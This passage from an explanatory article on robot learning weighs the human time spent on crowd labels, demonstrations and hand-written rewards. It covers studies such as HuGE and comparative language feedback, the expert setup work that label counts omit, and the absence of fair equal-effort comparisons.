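| Demonstrating by phone | 3.75 minutes per success | 48 demonstrations |
| Designing a reward for the toy grid | 1 hour | 3 rewards, of which one or two would be valid |

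The rates come from different tasks and people, so only the large differences mean much. They also don't show which output trains the best robot. If each label for a rank pair took four seconds, as in the crowd trial, labelling two coordinates in 1,024 pairs would take 2.3 hours, and labelling all nine factors in the hardest pushing task would take about 10 hours.

### The expert work that remains

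Someone who understands the robot still has to do several jobs that the label counts leave out:

- choose the properties or write the question, along with instructions that annotators will understand
- set up the goal, such as a door at the right angle, and photograph it
- give a few demonstrations if the robot needs them to get started
- place the cameras so that the images show what matters
- return the scene to its starting state after each attempt, or build a device that does
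- screen the annotators and check what the robot really achieved.

These jobs can easily take longer than the labelling. HuGE's real robot needed about 130 labels to learn to pick up and place an object, or roughly 9 minutes at the crowd's rate. Its five starting demonstrations would take 19 minutes at RoboTurk's rate. The robot practised for 20 hours, using a purpose-built reset mechanism. The comparison leaves out the time the researchers spent building that mechanism.

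Any robot that learns by practice needs cameras, resets and checks, whether its reward comes from labels or another source. Pure imitation avoids the long practice, but the demonstrator still has to reset the scene between recordings.

In simulation, Torne and colleagues found that asking people for labels more often reduced the practice the robot needed but increased the total number of labels. They suggest asking often on a real robot, where practice is usually the bottleneck, and less often in simulation.

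A project that trains many tasks can spread the initial work over all of them, especially if it uses reusable labels such as rank pairs. A general-purpose reward model needs only a new instruction for each new task, if the model works in the new scene.

### Showing how or judging the result

A demonstration shows what to do at every step and also provides many comparisons. If later states count as closer to the goal, a demonstration with 100 states provides 4,950 ordered pairs, more than the 109 people in the crowd trial supplied altogether. But these pairs all come from one successful path, so they don't show whether a state off that path is promising, whereas human comparisons can include states the robot reaches by mistake.

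Demonstrations are therefore a strong option when a person can easily control the robot to do the task, but they are much less useful when nobody can, as with the simulated robot's backflips.

Labels also let a robot outperform its teacher, as in the nut-and-peg experiment with named axes. Training only by imitation doesn't favor movements that are faster or gentler than those demonstrated. Written rewards share this advantage, as Eureka's pen spinning shows.

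Weak labels and demonstrations work well together. In HuGE's simulations, starting from five imperfect demonstrations greatly reduced the practice the robot needed, and it performed better than it did by imitating those demonstrations alone. Torne and colleagues describe their method as a complement to demonstrations, not a replacement.

### Comparisons at equal effort

The combined method received labels on top of the same five demonstrations, so that experiment does not show that labels are a better use of time than demonstrations. A fair test would give the other policy as many extra demonstrations as people could record in the time spent labelling.

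Studies that measure people's time mostly compare variants of one approach. Mandlekar and colleagues timed demonstrations given with different controllers. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) compared preferences with short spoken-style corrections such as "move farther from the stove". The corrections were 11.3% more time-efficient, and users rated the results 23.9% higher. A user can give a correction after watching only one attempt, but the method first needs pairs of attempts with descriptions of how they differ.

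*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* equalises computation but not human work. HuGE's comparison used a simple, untuned hand-written reward, so it doesn't show what an expert could have achieved in the three hours the crowd spent labelling. The evidence supports the claim that an individual label is cheap and needs little skill, but nobody has measured whether training a finished robot this way costs less.
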